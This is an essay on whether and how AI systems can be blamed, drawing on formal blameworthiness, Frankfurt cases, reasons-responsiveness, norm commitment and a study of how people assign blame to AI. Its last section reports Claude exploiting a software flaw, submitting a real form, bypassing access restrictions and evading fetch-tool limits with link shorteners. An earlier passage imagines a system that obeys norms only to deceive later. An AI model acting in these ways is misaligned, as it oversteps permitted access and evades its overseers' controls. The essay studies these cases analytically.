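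### Blame for options that nobody considered

People often blame one another for not thinking. Suppose a cook leaves a pan of oil on the heat while she answers the phone, and the kitchen burns down. She didn't weigh turning off the heat against leaving it on, because she never thought about it, but her flatmates will still blame her. If responsibility for an act required deliberating about it, no one could be blamed for negligence.

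Defenders of the requirement can look for an earlier decision that the person did weigh. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, describe a driver who has had several beers, thinks an accident unlikely and runs over a pedestrian. He may have decided to drink knowing that he would drive home. They also describe a doctor who believes a drug is harmless and gives it to a patient with a heart condition, who dies. The doctor had received a specific warning about such patients but was too lazy to read it.

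An earlier decision is harder to find in the doctor's case. He may never have considered whether to read the warning. It may just have sat on his desk while he did other things. The blame seems to rest on what he could and should have considered, whether or not he did.

Responsibility seems to require the ability to deliberate, but not its use on every occasion. If an AI system can compare consequences when a task calls for it, and meets any other conditions for responsibility, then evidence that it merely reacted on one occasion wouldn't by itself excuse it. Likewise, a developer that releases an untested product can't defend itself by saying that nobody thought to test it.

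### A formula for blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a degree of blameworthiness between 0 and 1. They compare the action that the agent took, a, with an alternative, a′, by asking how much likelier a made the bad outcome:

δ = max(0, P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if a′))

They then reduce this figure if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

blameworthiness of a relative to a′ = δ × [N − max(C(a′) − C(a), 0)] / N

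C is the cost of an action, for example in effort, time or danger. Whoever makes the judgement chooses N, a number greater than the cost of any available action. The larger N is, the less cost reduces blame. The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest figure for any alternative.

They consider how much an agent would have to sacrifice, because of cases like Bob's. Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. By doing nothing, he raised the chance of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but hardly anyone would blame him.

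Suppose that turning left on map 7 has a 0.4 chance of injuring the worker and turning right has a 0.1 chance. The right branch is steeper and takes 2 more units of energy. If N is 10, the blameworthiness of turning left relative to turning right is:

(0.4 − 0.1) × (10 − 2) / 10 = 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

If N were 100, the figure would be 0.294, almost the whole difference in risk. Now suppose that the machine could also wait for the worker to leave, or sound a horn before turning left. With N at 10 again:

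| Alternative to turning left | Chance of injury | Extra cost | Blameworthiness of turning left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn right | 0.1 | 2 | 0.24 |
| Wait for the worker to leave | 0 | 7 | 0.12 |
| Sound the horn, then turn left | 0.15 | 0 | 0.25 |

The overall degree is 0.25, which comes from failing to sound the horn. Waiting is the safest alternative, but it is so burdensome that failing to wait counts for less than failing to sound the horn.

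The formula doesn't require the machine to represent the horn, or anything else, as an option. All three junction machines could therefore receive the same score. The formula measures how much better the agent could have done, on the assumption that the agent is something we can blame, so we can't use it to test that assumption.

The formula covers negligence because the probabilities need not be the agent's own. For the drunk driver and the lazy doctor, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the probabilities that each should have had. This approach is difficult to apply to the junction. If the map doesn't mark the worker, the machine has no way of finding out about him, and the builders are the ones who should have known that workers use the track.

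The degree of blameworthiness is also specific to each outcome. Suppose six people will die if you do nothing. Pulling a lever would cut one person's chance of dying to 0.2 but wouldn't help the other five. If pulling it has no downside and you don't do it, your degree of blameworthiness is 0.8 for that person's death and zero for the others.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat blameworthiness as one part of moral responsibility, along with causation and intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it wouldn't have taken the action had the outcome been the same either way. The tracing machine would have turned left even if this had no effect on the worker, so the injury is an unintended side effect. They observe that people may be blameworthy for bad outcomes they didn't intend, but that we don't usually praise people for unintended good ones. Deliberation may therefore matter more for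 praise than for blame. We might blame the cook for a fire she never thought about, but we wouldn't praise her if the smoke drove away a burglar.

### Frankfurt's cases

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible even when they had no real alternative. In a typical example, Jones is thinking about shooting Smith. Black, who also wants Smith dead, has secretly put a device in Jones's brain that will make him shoot if he shows any sign of deciding not to. Jones decides to shoot for his own reasons, and the device does nothing. He couldn't have avoided shooting Smith, but he seems just as blameworthy as he would have been without the device.

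Critics reply that Jones did have an alternative, since he could have begun to decide against shooting, which would have set off the device. Frankfurt's defenders answer that such a slight alternative can't be what makes Jones blameworthy.

List sides with those who think free will requires alternatives. Martin Luther supposedly said "I can do no other" when asked to renounce his criticism of the Church, and Dennett regarded this as a free act without an alternative. List replies that Luther could have renounced it, but only by abandoning his values, which he was unwilling to do. This is a convincing account of Luther, but it doesn't deal with Jones, because the device would have made Jones shoot no matter what he valued.

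The formula for blameworthiness gives different results depending on what Jones knows. If he knows nothing about the device, he believes Smith will live unless he shoots him, so δ is 1 by his own probabilities. If he knows about the device, he expects Smith to die either way, so δ is 0 and he isn't blameworthy under the formula, even if he shoots Smith gladly. This seems wrong, and it suggests that blame depends partly on why he shot.

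Frankfurt's cases remove one objection to holding a deterministic machine responsible, since they suggest that an agent can be responsible without having been able to do otherwise. But they don't support the claim that responsibility requires deliberation. Jones seems blameworthy whether he compared shooting Smith with sparing him or shot in a rage without considering anything else.

### Responding to reasons

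John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed that an agent is responsible for an act only if the process that produced it is responsive to reasons. On their account, the process must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, including some moral reasons, and be able to produce a different action in response to at least some of them. *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) lists this view among the main accounts of how an agent must be related to an action to be responsible for it.

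Jones can meet this condition despite the device. Perhaps he would have decided not to shoot if he had seen that Smith was carrying a child. The device would then have taken over, but Fischer and Ravizza leave it out when they ask how Jones's own process would have responded, because it played no part in what actually happened. Someone doesn't meet the condition if they wash their hands compulsively and would go on washing while the house burned down.

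The tracing machine responds to some reasons, such as a change in what a token is worth. But because it ranks outcomes only by points, it would turn left whether the left branch had no workers, one or ten. This seems to best explain why we don't blame it, even though it compares its options and controls its turn.

The builders could take 100 points off any outcome that includes an injury. The machine would then go right to avoid the worker, as a decent driver would. But its choices wouldn't make much moral sense. It would avoid a scratch as strongly as a death, and it would run down a worker for a token worth 200 points. Researchers could look for a pattern that makes more moral sense in an AI system's choices by varying how serious an injury is, whether the person has agreed to the risk and what the system stands to gain. These experiments would resemble outcome devaluation, but they would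 change the moral reasons for an action instead of the value of a reward.

A system could pass such tests by learning the pattern of human moral judgements from text and reproducing it, without understanding why injuries matter. Fischer and Ravizza also require that the process be the agent's own, which they take to mean, in part, that the agent has come to see itself as a fair target of other people's reactions. It isn't obvious what would count as evidence of that in a machine.

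### Breaking ties

Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, discuss choices that reasons don't settle. They borrow an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang, in which you have to choose between becoming a philosopher and becoming a trapeze artist. You have considered every reason, and neither career is favoured over the other. Chang thinks you can then commit yourself to some consideration, such as a secret love of sequins, and by an act of will make it your reason for becoming a trapeze artist.

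Swanepoel and Corks argue that the ability to break a tie between options by making something one's reason for choosing is a hallmark of agency, and that current AI lacks it. Their evidence comes from groups of neural networks that vote on a classification. If equal numbers vote for "dog" and "cat", engineers can have the program pick the animal that was more common in the training data, or the one for which the networks were more confident on average. If that doesn't break the tie, the program might use the networks' index numbers or choose at random. The program doesn't make anything its reason in any of these cases.

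They contrast this with a hiring manager who has two equally good candidates and decides to count one's membership of a debating club in that person's favour. An observer might find this arbitrary, but the membership becomes the manager's own reason.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the networks' votes are exactly equal and the two careers probably aren't. *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, a paper on how AI could help people choose, distinguishes exact ties from hard choices, in which neither option is better but they aren't equally good either, so you can't simply pick one. An extra £100 a year from the circus would break an exact tie, but you would probably feel as torn as before. We therefore can't infer much about how an AI system would handle a hard choice from how engineers break exact ties in a classifier.

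Weighing options is even weaker evidence of responsibility in language models. A model could write that it will give weight to one consideration and then do so in later decisions, but it might just be producing the kind of text people write in such situations. Researchers could check whether the commitment lasts when circumstances change, though that wouldn't settle whether the model had willed anything.

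The ability to break ties also seems to have little to do with most blame. A thief who wants your money more than he wants to be honest isn't facing a tie, and he is responsible for the theft even without a willed reason. Swanepoel and Corks offer the ability as one of several features of agency. Making it a condition of responsibility would excuse far too many people.

### Commitment to norms

Fleig-Goldstein argues that an AI system can be accountable if it has strong enough commitments to the relevant norms, such as traffic laws for a self-driving car. Commitment differs from obedience because a committed person may break the norm, but she will then criticise herself, or accept criticism from others, and try to do better.

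Beliefs and intentions are hard to identify inside an AI system, so Fleig-Goldstein looks for commitment in behaviour. A system is committed to an end if it keeps pursuing that end as well as it can when its limitations change, switching methods when the old one is no longer the best available. Fleig-Goldstein calls this capacity meta-reflection. Commitment can be stronger or weaker. For example, one vegan eats meat when hungry if a restaurant serves nothing else, while another refuses it until she is starving on a desert island. The second is more strongly committed if she gives way in only some of the conditions in which the first does.

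GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would often answer that 3 + 3 is 6 and then agree that it is 7 if the user insisted. GPT-4 kept answering 6. Fleig-Goldstein takes this as a sign of a real but limited commitment to norms of rationality. Some image generators, by contrast, drew an elephant when a user asked for a room with no elephant, apologised when corrected, and drew another elephant.

Whether a failure is blameworthy depends on what caused it. Fleig-Goldstein gives the example of a driver who misses a change in the speed limit:

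| Why the driver missed the sign | Kind of limitation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Another car was overtaking dangerously | Excusable | Wrong, but not blameworthy |
| Worries about work overwhelmed the driver | Forgivable | Blameworthy, but still a competent driver |
| The driver was drunk, and then did it twice more | Undermines competence | Not accountable as a driver, and should lose the licence |

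The categories depend mostly on whether the driver could improve. The hard cases for AI are failures that people don't share, such as losing track of information in the middle of a long text. Fleig-Goldstein thinks society will have to make new decisions about which of these to excuse.

A system can deliberate less and still be more committed to a goal. Suppose the tracing machine's battery is too low to trace both branches. If it starts tracing anyway and runs out of power at the fork, it has kept to its usual way of deliberating but collected no points. If it switches to stored scores and reaches a token, it deliberates less but shows a stronger commitment to collecting points. Neither response shows any commitment to keeping workers safe, which is the norm that matters if someone is standing on the track.

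Fleig-Goldstein accepts that, on this account, some surprising things have commitments. For example, a toaster that went to the bread box when it was empty, and ordered more bread online, would be committed to making toast. But Fleig-Goldstein argues that such weak commitments don't make anything responsible.

A harder case is a system that recycles only to make people trust it, so that it can deceive them later. Fleig-Goldstein says that this system is committed to recycling, as part of a larger commitment to deceiving people. But if so, a system could appear to have the commitments that responsibility requires just by obeying the norms for as long as that was useful. Researchers would need to test it in conditions where breaking a norm would better serve its larger aim, but a system that recognised the test might still obey.

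The account also implies that no one can be both competent and irredeemably bad. Fleig-Goldstein thinks that a person who persistently can't adjust lacks the capacity for commitment and isn't a fitting target of blame, although others may still have to confine them. Many people would disagree. A contract killer, for example, may understand that murder is wrong and be able to stop, but have no intention of doing so.

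### How people blame AI systems

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied how people actually assign blame when an AI system does harm. In each of their five experiments, participants read about an AI system and a user whose actions led to the hacking of bank accounts. They then rated each one's causal role and blame from 0 to 100. In one experiment, three groups of just over 50 people read versions in which the AI had different amounts of freedom. Their average ratings for blame were as follows:

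| Version of the story | AI | User |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking banks | 47 | 87 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and the AI chooses hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI decides for itself to seek power, and chooses hacking as a means | 73 | 49 |

People blamed the AI much more when it chose the means, and whether it also chose the goal made almost no difference. They blamed whichever party selected the harmful action. This does not show that weighing options makes a system responsible, because the stories varied who made the decision, not whether the AI compared hacking with anything else. The user in the second story had also asked for nothing illegal. To test the effect of deliberation, experimenters would have to keep the hacking the same and vary only whether the AI had considered a lawful way to make money.

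Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles, so that an AI instructed a person. When the AI told the person to make money and the person chose to hack banks, participants rated the person's blame at about 94 and the AI's at about 25. An AI that made the same choice when instructed by a person had received 74. When the AI specifically told the person to hack banks, participants still blamed the person more, at about 87 compared with 57 for the AI. People seem to expect a human to refuse such an instruction, and may doubt that an AI is free to refuse.

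Another experiment divided the AI into a language model, which interpreted the request and planned the steps, and a tool that carried them out. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated the tool's blame at 79 and the language model's at 70. If people mainly blamed the part that did the thinking, the language model should have scored higher. Participants may have been responding to how close each part was to the harm. Dividing the AI also reduced the user's blame from 50 to 28.

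In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story. The developer had either ignored tests showing that the system could attack banks or failed to run such tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause and judged the developer about equally in both versions. This fits the idea that people blame negligence as well as conscious risk-taking, although the rest of the story also differed between the versions. Adding the developer lowered the ratings for the user but hardly changed those for the AI, so participants weren't dividing up a fixed amount of blame.

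The participants, from the UK and US, judged invented cases. Their ratings can't show that an AI system deserves blame, and Carro and Lagnado present their work as descriptive. The results may still matter in court, because legal decisions about causation often rely on common sense.

### Claude's actions on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described several kinds of unintended action by its model Claude. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It had worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

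Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic reported minimal real-world impact and considered these actions significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

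Take the link-shortening services, which replace a web address with a shorter one that leads to the same page. Suppose the fetching tool refuses an address and Claude tries a shortened version. At least three processes could lead to this:

- Claude has learned to respond to a blocked address by shortening it, and does so without considering anything else.
- Claude compares the shortener with another way of getting the page and picks the one more likely to work.
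- Claude also considers stopping and reporting the problem, recognises that the shortener would evade a limit, and uses it anyway.

The request looks the same in each case. Claude's written reasoning might help distinguish them, though it may not faithfully reflect how Claude decided. Claude would pass the deliberation test in the second and third cases, but it would have treated the limit as a reason against what it did only in the third. That difference seems to matter more for blame than whether Claude compared options.

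Whichever process was at work, Claude presumably could have stopped, and stopping would have done little harm beyond leaving a task unfinished. The blameworthiness formula would therefore give evading the limit a high score in all three cases, even if Claude was acting out of habit. As with the junction machines, the score is based on the assumption that Claude is an appropriate target of blame.

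Researchers could test that assumption by repeating the task on a copy of the website and changing the reasons for respecting the limit. They might say that the limit protects patients' records, or that the form goes to an emergency service. If Claude stopped when the reasons were serious and carried on when the limit was plainly a mistake, it would show some responsiveness to moral reasons. If it carried on regardless, it would be more like the tracing machine with the worker on the track.

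On Fleig-Goldstein's account, the same action would be evidence about two commitments. Claude found another route when the direct one was blocked, which suggests a commitment to finishing the task. But if it was also committed to respecting the limit, that commitment gave way as soon as the limit interfered with the task. Whether this failure is forgivable would depend largely on whether Claude did better after correction.

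No answer to these questions reduces Anthropic's responsibility. The company trained Claude, chose its tools and ran the evaluations, so in these cases the developer was largely also the user. List cites the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who holds that machines like this don't act independently of people and that we should see them as partners in a collaboration that humans initiate, supervise and manage. List partly disagrees because he thinks a system can make its own choices once it is running, but even on his view a person started it.

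Anthropic also had alternatives. It could have run the evaluations without live web access, which would have made the tests less realistic but almost eliminated the chance of submitting a real form during one. To judge the company fairly, we would have to use the risk it should have expected beforehand, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do for the doctor. For any action after the July report, our estimate of that risk should include what the company had already learned from its earlier incidents.

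Responsibility can also mean having to answer for what happened, which Anthropic could do in ways that Claude could not. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and published its account. Claude could help explain why it submitted a form, but it had no authority to decide whether the next evaluation would run on the live web.
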